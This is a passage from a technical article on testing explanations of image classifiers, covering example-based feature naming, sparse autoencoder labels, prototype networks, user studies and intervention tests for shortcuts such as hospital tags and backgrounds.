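They explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences about similar things have similar representations and so form clusters, and the ten sentences furthest in any direction often come from the same cluster. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the cluster furthest in a given direction differs from one collection to the next. Some annotators also found many more patterns than others, with one averaging 0.56 per set and another 1.6.

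Some directions kept their meaning across collections. For each neuron, the researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

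Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to use several collections and suggest looking for the same illusion in images. The developer of an X-ray classifier can easily check for it by ranking the images from two hospitals separately and seeing whether the same name fits both sets of top images.

### Testing a name on unseen images

A better procedure treats the name as a hypothesis and gives it a chance to fail:

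1. Draw images from the whole range of the unit's activations, for example a few from each tenth of the active images, and add some inactive ones.
2. Write a name that is specific enough for another person to decide whether a new image fits it.
3. Use the name to predict the unit's activation on images that played no part in choosing it.
4. Report precision and recall, along with the activation level that counts as active.

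If we treat the unit as a detector of what its name describes, precision is the share of images activating it that fit the name, and recall is the share of images fitting the name that activate it.

Suppose the 20 images that activate a unit most strongly all show wheels, so a developer calls it a wheel unit. The developer then draws 200 images at random from all those that activate the unit, and 60 of them show wheels, so precision is 30%. The developer also collects 200 random images of wheels, and 150 of them activate the unit, so recall is 75%. Each estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

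Judging by the top 20 images, precision had seemed to be 100%. The unit is active on most wheels, but 70% of the images that activate it show something else. The developer should look at these other 140 images, which might show plates, clocks and coins. If they do, "round objects" would be a better name, but the developer would have to test it on new images because the name was based on these 140.

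These figures fit a collection of 100,000 images like this one:

| | Wheel | No wheel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Inactive | 1,000 | 89,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

The top 20 are only 0.2% of the images that activate the unit. 75% of the wheel images activate it, compared with about 7% of the others, so the name is informative even though it is a poor description.

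Overall accuracy would hide the problem. Predicting that the unit would be active whenever an image showed a wheel, and only then, would be right for 92,000 of the 100,000 images, but predicting that it would never be active would be right for 90,000.

Some researchers treat a unit's name as a predictor of its activation, rather than the unit as a detector of wheels. The two percentages stay the same but their labels are swapped, so 75% becomes the precision and 30% the recall. A report should say in words what each number measures.

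### Names for the features of sparse autoencoders

Units that respond to cats, foxes and cars have led many researchers to look for better parts to name. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites one layer's activations as a combination of a few learned directions, known as features, out of a very large set. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives a standard form:

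$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the layer's list of activations, $h$ is the list of feature activations and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$ from those features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the lists $b_E$ and $b_D$ to make $\mathcal{L}$ small. The first term of $\mathcal{L}$ penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises feature activation, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active at once.

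Some autoencoders have a million features, so researchers usually ask a language model to name them. Most of this work is on text, but the choice of examples raises the same problem as with images. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an older protocol in which GPT-4 receives five of the 20 text fragments that activate a feature most strongly and suggests an explanation. Another model uses this explanation to predict the feature's activation on each word in five other top fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and half of the fragments used to calculate it were chosen for their high activation.

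*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports significantly better scores for names the language model based on examples from the whole range than for names it based on top examples alone. Adding more examples made less difference. One score was 0.71 with ten examples, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60.

That score came from detection, in which a judge, usually another language model, reads the name and decides which new texts fit it. In a stricter variant called fuzzing, the judge decides whether the name fits particular highlighted words. For both tests, *Semantic Regexes* (2025) draws 50 active examples evenly from ten levels of activation.

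Papers from 2026 differ in how much of a feature's activation range they examine. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases each name on up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range, and tests it on separate articles. Some of the test examples where the feature is inactive are deliberately hard, because a similar feature is active on them. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the judge has to predict each document's level of activation, so a name that fits only the top examples should score badly. But *ScopeSAE* (2026) had GPT-4o name and score each feature from its top examples alone. The researchers compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of people, but this can't show what the feature does in the rest of its range.

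The invented wheel unit shows how much the choice of test examples can matter. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores a name by the harmonic mean of two shares:

$$I = \frac{2\,r^{+} r^{-}}{r^{+} + r^{-}}$$

$r^{+}$ is the share of active images that fit the name, and $r^{-}$ is the share of inactive images that don't. When both sets of images are chosen at random, "wheels" has $r^{+} = 0.30$ and $r^{-} = 0.99$, which gives a score of 0.46. If the active images all came from the top 20, $r^{+}$ would be 1 and the score would be above 0.99.

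Even the lower score gives almost no information about recall. Only 1,000 of the 90,000 inactive images show a wheel, so a judge who looks at a few random inactive images will rarely see one. Measuring how often the unit misses wheels requires collecting images of wheels.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did the equivalent for text in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They measured the feature's sensitivity, the share of the new texts that activated it. Of 1,347 features whose names had scored at least 0.9 in the usual kind of test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

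A feature could also fail this test because the new texts were bad imitations. To check this, the researchers mixed 62 of the texts that had failed to activate their feature with real activating texts and unrelated ones, and asked people to judge them without knowing which were which. People called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts, so most of the failures were probably due to the features rather than to bad imitations.

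Most well-named features did well on this test, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded many features, including rare ones. They sampled 10,000 features from one autoencoder and kept 2,061. Rare features may be less reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of features active at a time, and measured whether each feature stayed active when a text was reworded without changing its meaning. When more features could be active, the reconstructions were better, but the rare features were less likely to stay active.

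Sensitivity matters when someone uses a feature as an alarm. If a feature named "hospital tag" is active on only half of the X-rays with a tag, finding it inactive on a patient's X-ray is weak evidence that there is no tag.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, returned to images, and to the old choice between real and synthesised examples. They chose pairs of unseen images that were similar overall but differed strongly in one feature's activation. A language model then had to pick the image with the higher activation, using different kinds of evidence about the feature. These are its results for photographs of birds, with features from DINOv3, a vision network:

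| Evidence | Right answers |
|---|---|
| A written description based on the top images | 62.8% |
| Top images | 66.3% |
| Top images and edited images | 68.2% |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% |

The researchers made the edited images by raising or lowering the feature inside the network and converting the result back into a picture. The top images for one feature showed birds with pale tails, but the feature might also have depended on the tail's pose or on whether the bird was flying. Raising the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature depended on colour.

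Low-activation images helped more than the edited ones, although finding them only required looking at the other end of the ranking. Borowski and colleagues had also found that low-activation images helped people. Gu and colleagues tested eight combinations of dataset and network, and adding these images to the top images improved accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Adding edited images as well improved accuracy by up to 1.8 points more in seven combinations and lowered it in the eighth.

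Gu and colleagues found that editing a feature of a small image patch changed that feature's activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. An edited picture can therefore show a change that has little to do with the feature it is supposed to explain.

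## Classifiers that decide by comparing with stored images

The displays described so far all come from a search separate from the classification, so they can include images that didn't affect the label. Some researchers avoid this by building classifiers that compute their labels from stored images and then show those images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) argue in *This Looks Like That* that prototypes found afterwards take no part in the model's computation, so explanations based on them aren't always faithful to its decisions. Classifiers that use stored images directly probably provide the best argument for example images, because the images they show affected the label.

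### A nearest-neighbour vote

The simplest design is a vote among similar images. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built one from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network:

1. Run every training image through the network and store 2,048 numbers that summarise its last convolutional layer.
2. Do the same for the new image, called the query, and rank the stored images by their cosine distance from it.
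3. Take the 20 nearest images and give the query their most common label.

The share of the 20 votes that went to the winning label serves as a confidence score. The researchers' display showed this score and up to five of the images that voted for that label. Those images did count toward the result, but so did any that voted for other labels, which the display left out.

If Model B classified by this kind of vote, the 20 nearest images to a new tagged X-ray would all have tags, and about 18 of them would come from sick patients. The model would label the new patient diseased, whether or not the patient had a lesion. The display would show X-rays from five sick patients with visible lesions. All five images would have counted in the vote, but the lesions in them would not have affected the result.

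### Prototype networks

Chen and colleagues' prototype network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of images. They trained it on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 positions, with a list of numbers $z$ at each position.
2. The network compares every position with every prototype $p_j$, a stored list of the same length. There are ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all.
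3. For each prototype, it keeps only the best match anywhere in the photograph:

$$s_j = \max_{z}\, \log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\epsilon}$$

4. It multiplies each similarity $s_j$ by a weight, adds up the results for each species $k$, and chooses the species with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, these similarities correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. In another example, a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype head and 4.392 to a prototype wing. If both weights were 1, these matches would add 10.891 to the score for that species.

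During training, the network learns to place parts of each photograph near at least one prototype of the right species and away from prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch representation from a training photograph of the same species. This step makes the display faithful because the numbers in the formula now come from a real photograph.

The picture of a prototype is less exact. Chen and colleagues draw a rectangle around the 5% of pixels where the enlarged similarity map is strongest. As with Ulrich and Fong's region search, parts of the image outside the rectangle may have contributed to the match.

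ProtoPNet's accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. Chen and colleagues tried it with six kinds of convolutional network, and its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below the ordinary version (78.0% against 81.5%) to 2.9 points above it (78.0% against 75.1%). Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a viewer would then have 30 prototypes to check for each species.

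### Matching patches between images

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also built two classifiers that show which parts of the query matched which parts of the stored images. Both take the 50 nearest images from the whole-image ranking and divide each image into 49 patches. They then rerank the 50 by each one's five most important pairs of matching patches and take a vote among the new top 20.

The EMD-Corr classifier pairs the patches using the earth mover's distance, which is the least effort needed to rearrange one image's patches into the other's. The CHM-Corr classifier instead uses a separate program that finds corresponding points in two images.

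In one case, the whole-image vote labelled an ibex as a parachute because it stood against a blue sky with clouds. CHM-Corr mostly matched parts of the animal and got the label right. Over whole test sets, the differences were small:

| Accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNet with a misleading patch | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 55.04% | 85.83% |
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 74.77% | 59.30% | 85.46% |
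| EMD-Corr | 74.93% | 59.43% | 84.98% |
| CHM-Corr | 74.40% | 59.86% | 83.27% |

The misleading patch was a small picture designed to make ResNet-50 label everything a toaster. All three comparison methods resisted it better than ResNet-50 did, although they started from the same kind of features.

Patch matching could expose a classifier's reliance on a hospital tag. If one of the five boxes repeatedly fell on the corner of the X-ray where the tag appears, a viewer would have good reason to be suspicious. But the boxes show only what affected the second ranking, so a tag could help determine which 50 images made the shortlist without ever getting a box.

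The boxes also might not cover the features that should identify a bird. When the researchers replaced the patches CHM-Corr chose with five body parts that bird guides recommend, such as the beak and tail, accuracy fell from 83.27% to about 81.5%. They note that CHM-Corr's patches didn't necessarily cover the bird, so some of its accuracy may have come from the background.

### Re-ranking the answers of an existing classifier

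Developers often can't retrain their classifier. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) leaves it unchanged and adds a comparator, a second network that estimates whether two images belong to the same class. The system takes the classifier's ten most likely classes and finds the training image in each that is nearest to the input. It then multiplies the classifier's confidence in each class by the comparator's score for the input and that class's training image.

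Suppose the classifier gives "Caspian tern" 0.50 and "elegant tern" 0.30, and the comparator scores their nearest images 0.4 and 0.9. The products are 0.20 and 0.27, so the label changes to elegant tern.

This raised accuracy on birds from 85.83% to 88.59% for the best classifier and from 62.98% to 74.46% for a weaker one. The best results on cars and dogs improved by 1.33 and 0.49 points. The comparator needed its own learned measure of similarity. Ranking the ten classes by similarity alone gave the right answer on 87.72% of the bird photographs with the trained comparator, compared with 60.20% with cosine similarity in the classifier's own representation.

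The ten images therefore show what the system used to revise the label. They don't show how the original classifier arrived at its ten candidates, as Nguyen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The comparator also doesn't give reasons for its scores.

### How people use these displays

A faithful display can still persuade people to accept wrong labels. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen asked about 60 people per method to judge bird labels, half of them wrong. Everyone saw six typical photographs of the predicted species before each trial, along with the model's confidence. The acceptance rates below follow from the accuracies they report:

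| Additional display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 89.9% | 58.8% | 31.1 points |
| Images from the nearest-neighbour vote | about 96% | 66.8% | about 29.5 points |
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 86.0% | 46.6% | 39.4 points |

The images from the vote made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong labels, much as neighbours shown after the classifier had decided did with dog breeds. CHM-Corr made people more sceptical, especially of wrong labels. The groups judged different models' predictions, so the comparison isn't exact. But hiding the boxes while keeping the same images lowered CHM-Corr users' overall accuracy from 69.72% to 65.72%, which suggests that the boxes helped.

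On ImageNet the boxes made no significant difference. People judging ResNet-50 without any additional display did best, at 81.56%, while users of the nearest-neighbour vote averaged 75.76%.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested a display that showed one image from each of the five most likely species instead of five images from the predicted species. With this display, people rejected 49.31% of wrong labels, up from 22.28%, but accepted 79.78% of correct labels, down from 90.99%. Their overall accuracy rose from 54.55% to 64.58%.

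Half of those labels were wrong, though, whereas the system is right 88.59% of the time in normal use. At that rate, people with the five-species display would decide correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 83% for the other group. The five-species display is better for catching errors but would lead to more wrong decisions overall. It also showed only five of the ten images that the system used in its calculation.

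### When the model's similarity differs from a person's

All these designs accurately show which stored images or patches the classifier used in its decision, but not which property made two patches similar. A viewer who sees a bird's head next to another bird's head will assume that the model matched their shape or markings.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption by giving ProtoPNet a shortcut that people can hardly see. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed their training photographs heavily, as JPEG files at 20% quality. The traces of compression then worked like a hospital tag. The researchers tested each model on photographs compressed in the same way and on the uncompressed originals:

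| Network inside ProtoPNet | Same 100 species compressed | No species compressed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19% | 44.75% | 35.4 points |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14% | 46.12% | 36.0 points |
| VGG-19 | 81.08% | 49.60% | 31.5 points |

The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the entire drop came from the species with compressed photographs. If both halves of the species had the same number of test photographs, ResNet-18's accuracy on the compressed photographs fell by about 71 points.

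On compressed photographs, ProtoPNet's display showed sensible matches between similar-looking parts of birds. Removing the compression made the similarity scores drop sharply, although the photographs looked almost the same to a person. ProtoPNet had matched the patches partly by their compression, which a picture of a matching patch can't show.

Hoffmann and colleagues reduced the problem by compressing training photographs at random, whatever the species. The ResNet-18 version then scored 76.32% on uncompressed photographs and 74.70% on the selectively compressed set. An ordinary ResNet-18 ProtoPNet scored 75.75% on uncompressed photographs, so the fix had little effect on accuracy there. Compression still affected similarity scores somewhat, and developers would have to suspect compression already to use this fix.

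Faint noise can make ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach. Training the model to resist such noise reduced how often this worked on a sample of photographs from 99.5% to 34.0%, but lowered the model's accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) directly compared models' similarity scores with people's judgements. The project had nearly 1,000 participants, with 50 in each study. It tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no comparisons with prototypes. Participants rated how similar each pair of patches matched by the model looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, almost no relationship. For ProtoPNet, the correlations were negative in both tasks but not statistically significant.

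Participants who saw the matching patches but not the species names believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. When they had to pick the correct prediction from four, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. The matches therefore contained some useful information, but not enough to rely on.

*HIVE* may have made the models look worse than they are. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people give unreliable answers when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also points out that participants didn't see the activation values that the models use to decide. These are reasonable criticisms of the ratings, but they don't affect the compression experiment, which measured the model's accuracy without relying on human judgment.

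### Correcting prototypes and separating properties

One response is to have a person check the prototypes. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) presents ProtoPDebug, which shows someone each prototype with the training images it matches most strongly. The person marks any prototype that responds to a shortcut, and the system uses these marks to correct the model. This should work well for a hospital tag, because the matching patches would all show the tag. It would be much less useful for compression, because the patches would all show birds' heads, with nothing obvious to mark.

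The person also has to check nearly every prototype. For a user study, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) added distracting patches to bird photographs and deliberately chose a model that had overfitted to them. Only 27 of its 1,509 prototypes clearly focused on the patches. Someone who checked 12 prototypes at random would miss all 27 about 80% of the time.

*LucidPPN* (2024) tries to show which property matched. One branch of the model receives a grey version of the photograph and handles shape and texture, while another handles colour. The model multiplies their outputs, so a developer can see how much each branch contributed to a match. This separates colour from everything else, but compression traces could still affect the grey branch, and the separation helps little with X-rays, which are already grey.

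### Newer prototype models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made prototypes easier to understand, but there is less evidence that it has solved the problem of hidden shortcuts. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users flag a prototype that seems to mix two concepts, sort its patches into two groups, and judge whether the resulting prototypes are more consistent. *EPIC* (2025) adds prototype explanations to already trained networks. People in its user study recognised correct predictions better than chance but had trouble identifying wrong ones, as with earlier methods.

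*Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that resemble the query more closely than those of the best earlier model, by an average of 17.06% across five datasets. This figure comes from two automatic measures of visual similarity, because human judgements, which the paper describes as ideal, weren't feasible. Closer resemblance might not help people, since very similar images can make a wrong label more convincing.

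The best recent evidence from people comes from *DisParQ* (2026), in which 120 participants each answered 42 questions about three prototype models. In half the questions, they had to find the region of an image where the model located a given prototype. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high with DisParQ as with PIP-Net, a widely used earlier model, and 2.1 times as high as with the third model, CFM. If people were right 60% of the time with PIP-Net, for example, they would be right 69% of the time with DisParQ.

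People can now better predict where the model will find a match, which is progress on one part of the problem. If a prototype responded to a hospital tag, they would probably notice sooner. But someone can point to the right region without knowing what the model responds to there. In the compression experiment, for example, a person could have correctly pointed to the bird's head every time.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, give a more extreme example of the gap between the two kinds of similarity. They altered a recent prototype model, ProtoViT, so that all its prototypes came from photographs of cars, and it still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. They warn that such a change could be hard to notice when a display shows only small patches.

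## How to test a suspected cue by changing the image

Hoffmann and colleagues showed that ProtoPNet relied on image compression, despite its sensible-looking prototypes, by changing the photographs and measuring its accuracy again. In this kind of test, called an intervention, the tester changes one thing in an image, holds the rest fixed, and records whether the prediction changes. It works for any cue that the tester has thought of and knows how to edit.

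### The procedure

Suppose a developer suspects that a classifier uses a hospital tag. A sound test goes like this:

1. Describe the cue exactly enough for someone else to make the same edit, for example "this hospital's tag, at its usual size, in the top left corner".
2. Write down which result would count as reliance on the cue. Lotfinia and colleagues fixed their rule for sorting models into "uses image" and "ignores image" before they ran the main swap that the rule depended on.
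3. Draw images at random from those that lack the cue and that the model did not train on.
4. Add the cue to each image and run the model again. If there are images that already have the cue, remove it from those as a separate test.
5. Make an irrelevant change of the same size to the same images, such as a blank patch where the tag would go. This is the control.
6. Count how many labels change under each edit, and in which direction.
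7. Report the rates with an interval.

The usual interval formulas assume the images are independent, which is wrong if some patients supplied several. In that case the developer can draw patients at random with replacement, keep all the images of each patient drawn, calculate the rate, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of these rates is the interval.

### The spurious score

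Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, defined a number for the effect of adding a cue. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the model gives image $x$, let $x \oplus c$ be the same image with cue $c$ added, and let $j$ be the class that the cue goes with. The spurious score is:

$$S_{c,j} = P\big[\,f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j \text{ and } x \text{ lacks } c\,\big]$$

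The score is the share of images that switch to class $j$ when someone adds the cue, counting only images the model did not already assign to $j$. Model A, which uses only the lesion, would score 0 for the tag, and Model B, which uses only the tag, would score 1.

Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for at least one of the three cues they tested, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. These cut-offs gave them two clearly different groups of models for their experiments. They did not propose the cut-offs as a standard for deciding which models are safe to use, and many real classifiers probably fall between them.

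### A model that uses both the lesion and the tag

Model C is a third invented classifier. It gives each X-ray a lesion score from 0 to 1, adds 0.2 if there is a tag, and labels the patient diseased if the total is at least 0.5. A developer who doesn't know this takes 200 untagged X-rays that Model C labels healthy and makes two edited copies of each:

| Edit | Labels that change to "diseased" | Rate | 95% interval |
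|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag pasted in the corner | 46 of 200 | 23% | 18% to 29% |
| Blank patch pasted in the same place | 4 of 200 | 2% | 1% to 5% |

The difference is 21 percentage points, with an interval of about 15 to 27. The developer can conclude that the tag itself changes some of Model C's labels, since covering the same corner with a blank patch rarely does. With 20 X-rays and five flips, the interval for the tag's flip rate would have been 11% to 47%, which is too wide to be much use.

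The tag added 0.2 to Model C's total for all 200 X-rays, but only 46 (23%) had a lesion score high enough for this to change the label. The model also used the lesion score every time, so 23% is not the share of its decisions based on the tag. A developer who can see the model's numerical output should therefore report how far it moved as well as how often the label changed.

The 46 flips are also not all new errors. Some of these X-rays may come from sick patients whose faint lesions Model C had missed, and whom it now labels correctly for the wrong reason. The spurious score counts these flips too.

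The test also doesn't measure the effect of removing tags. Suppose the developer takes 400 tagged X-rays that Model C labels diseased, and only 20 have lesion scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Removing the tag will change the label on just those 20, or 5%, because the lesions in the others are obvious enough for the model to label them diseased without it. The same model can therefore look quite dependent on the tag when tags are added and hardly dependent when they are removed.

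Model C is neither spurious nor normal by Adebayo and colleagues' cut-offs. How much its score of 0.23 matters depends on whether the hospital will use tags. If it never does, this weakness will do no harm there. If it starts tagging every X-ray, Model C will give a "diseased" label to about 2,300 of every 10,000 similar patients it would otherwise call healthy. A model that scored 0.09 would count as normal but would still change the label of 900 of them. A developer should report the score and the control rate, not just the model's category, and work out the consequences for the intended use.

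### Masking the evidence

A tester can also hide the proper evidence, instead of adding a suspected shortcut, and check whether the model still gives the same label. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with 452 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn a box around a finding. They blacked out the box and ran each model again to see whether it still reported the finding. As controls, they blacked out a region of the same size in the far corner of the image, or in a matched position, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest.

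This is the share of correct answers that changed for a medical model that reads text and images, and for a simpler classifier that uses only images:

| | Marked region | Far corner | Matched position |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

The measured effect depends on the choice of control. Hiding the evidence changed an extra 27.9% of MedGemma's answers compared with the corner mask, but only an extra 18.2% compared with the matched, mirrored mask. The corner of an X-ray contains little anatomy, so masking it is a weak control. But the mirrored mask can be too strict, because some diseases affect both lungs and the mask may then hide real evidence.

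The image-only classifier seems to have hardly used the marked region. Still, it depended on the image, and changed 59.5% of its correct answers when the researchers gave it an X-ray from another patient with the opposite diagnosis. It may have used cues that accompany the disease, or proper evidence outside the box. Some patients had several boxes, and the mask covered only one of them. Two radiologists also checked a sample of 120 boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did.

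Two radiologists also took the masking test. One changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other only 13.3%. The rest of the image often showed enough to judge from, so a low rate isn't proof of a shortcut.

### Swapping the background

A background is harder to edit than a tag because it surrounds the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They might paste a bird onto a background from a randomly chosen class. As a control, they pasted it onto the background of a different bird photograph, so that the image was edited in the same way but the background was still typical of birds.

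The results for two versions of the same network, ResNet-50, show why the control was necessary:

| Training images | Original test photographs | Background from the same class | Background from a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Only the nine broad classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

Both networks lost about 20 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, so that comparison alone made them seem equally dependent on the background. But the network trained on all of ImageNet lost 13.9 of those points in the control, where the background still matched the class. It lost only another 6.0 points with the misleading background, compared with 14.3 for the other network. Xiao and colleagues explain that pasted images can have rough edges and traces of the old background, so it is important to compare them with other pasted images.

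They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier choose the background's class. This is much more alarming than the average drop of 14.3 points, but it measures how many objects have a misleading background, not what happens when someone picks a background at random.

More accurate networks were generally better at classifying images from the background alone, but backgrounds misled them less when the object was present. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use backgrounds too, particularly when an object is blurred. Swapping the background measures whether a classifier uses it, but someone still has to decide whether that use is appropriate.

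### Generated counterfactual images

A program can also choose the edit. Delzer and Bender describe counterfactual explainers, which look for a minimally changed version of an image that would get a different label. Comparing the two versions can reveal which features the classifier relied on. If the smallest change that switches the label from "healthy" to "diseased" is a faint mark in the corner, the classifier may be relying on that mark.

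Because the program keeps searching until the label changes, the change alone isn't evidence of anything. The developer has to look at what the program altered and decide whether it ought to matter. The alterations that change the label can also vary from image to image. If an X-ray has a lesion score of 0.4, either adding a tag or slightly darkening the lesion could push Model C's score over the threshold, but at a lesion score of 0.1, adding a tag wouldn't be enough.

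These images can also help correct a classifier. Delzer and Bender tried one method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, that adds the images to the training set to break the correlation between the shortcut and the label. It improved performance on new data more consistently than the other correction methods they compared.

The program that makes the edit has also learned from images, and it may have learned the same associations as the classifier. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues avoided using a neural network to fill the gaps left by removed objects. A network might learn to fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect, which would put back what the researchers were trying to remove.

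### Naturally occurring conflict cases

Conflict cases, such as real X-rays of sick patients without a tag, avoid these problems because nobody has edited them. Accuracy on such cases is also a direct measure of how well the classifier will do for those patients. But these images can differ from others in more than the cue. A patient with a collapsed lung and no chest drain may have a smaller collapse that is harder to see, so a lower score for these patients doesn't necessarily mean the classifier relied on drains.

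Natural conflict cases may also be scarce. Delzer and Bender's 200 validation images included only four. A classifier that got all four wrong could still have a true accuracy as high as 53% on such cases, by the calculation used for the upper bound on an error rate. Editing can produce hundreds of conflict cases from ordinary images. Where both kinds are available, it makes sense to use the edited images to test whether the cue changes the label, and the natural ones to check that the effect is not caused by the editing.

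### Removing or swapping the whole image

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to multimodal models, which receive a question along with an image. The suspected shortcut is answering from the question alone, and the simplest test is to remove the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six standard benchmarks without the images or video, and didn't mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from that description.

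Guessing accounts for part of the 70–80%. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and a model that is normally right 80% of the time would keep 62.5% of that accuracy by guessing at random. On another benchmark, about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them. If random guessing among the five options gives 20%, GPT-5.1 kept a little over half of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed, which is still a lot.

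Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows how much the wording of the questions reveals about the answers, though Asadi and colleagues don't claim that multimodal models never use images.

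The effect of removing the images depends heavily on the questions. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a newer benchmark of visual reasoning with 522 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and only 6.6% without them. It passed just four tasks on all three attempts when the images and videos were missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares ten subject areas and finds that images improved accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the area. A single average for how much models use images is therefore not very informative.

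Removing the image can also mislead because a model may give a default answer that is sometimes correct. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every chest X-ray with noise or a photograph of a cat. The three multimodal models that normally used the image then either declined to answer or said "no" to every question about whether a finding was present. Since "no" was sometimes correct, their remaining accuracy reflected this default and the mix of questions, and had little to do with how they read a real X-ray.

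Lotfinia and colleagues therefore relied mainly on swapping in an X-ray with the opposite answer. As a control, they also swapped in one with the same answer:

| | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer X-ray | Correct answers changed, same-answer X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |

Mistral changed its answers about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it changed, so its answers depended on the image but did not follow the finding. Without the control, it would have seemed to use the X-rays a little. Gemma's answers did follow the diagnosis, but the two patients differed in many ways, so it could have been responding to things that go with the disease, such as tubes and wires.

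A model may also stop using the image when it has an easier source of the answer. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-27B 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then swapped in a different X-ray, usually from the same patient, and repeated the questions. When the model had only the X-ray, 20.94% of its answers changed. When it also had the radiologist's report on the original X-ray, only 4.26% changed.

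Following the report may be sensible, because its writer was an expert who had seen the original image. But if the hospital attaches the wrong report, the X-ray will rarely correct the model's answer. In a version of the test with slightly different instructions, answers changed in 4.30% of trials where the swap changed the recorded finding and 4.81% of trials where it didn't. The few changes therefore didn't seem to track the disease, at least as the hospital's reports described it.

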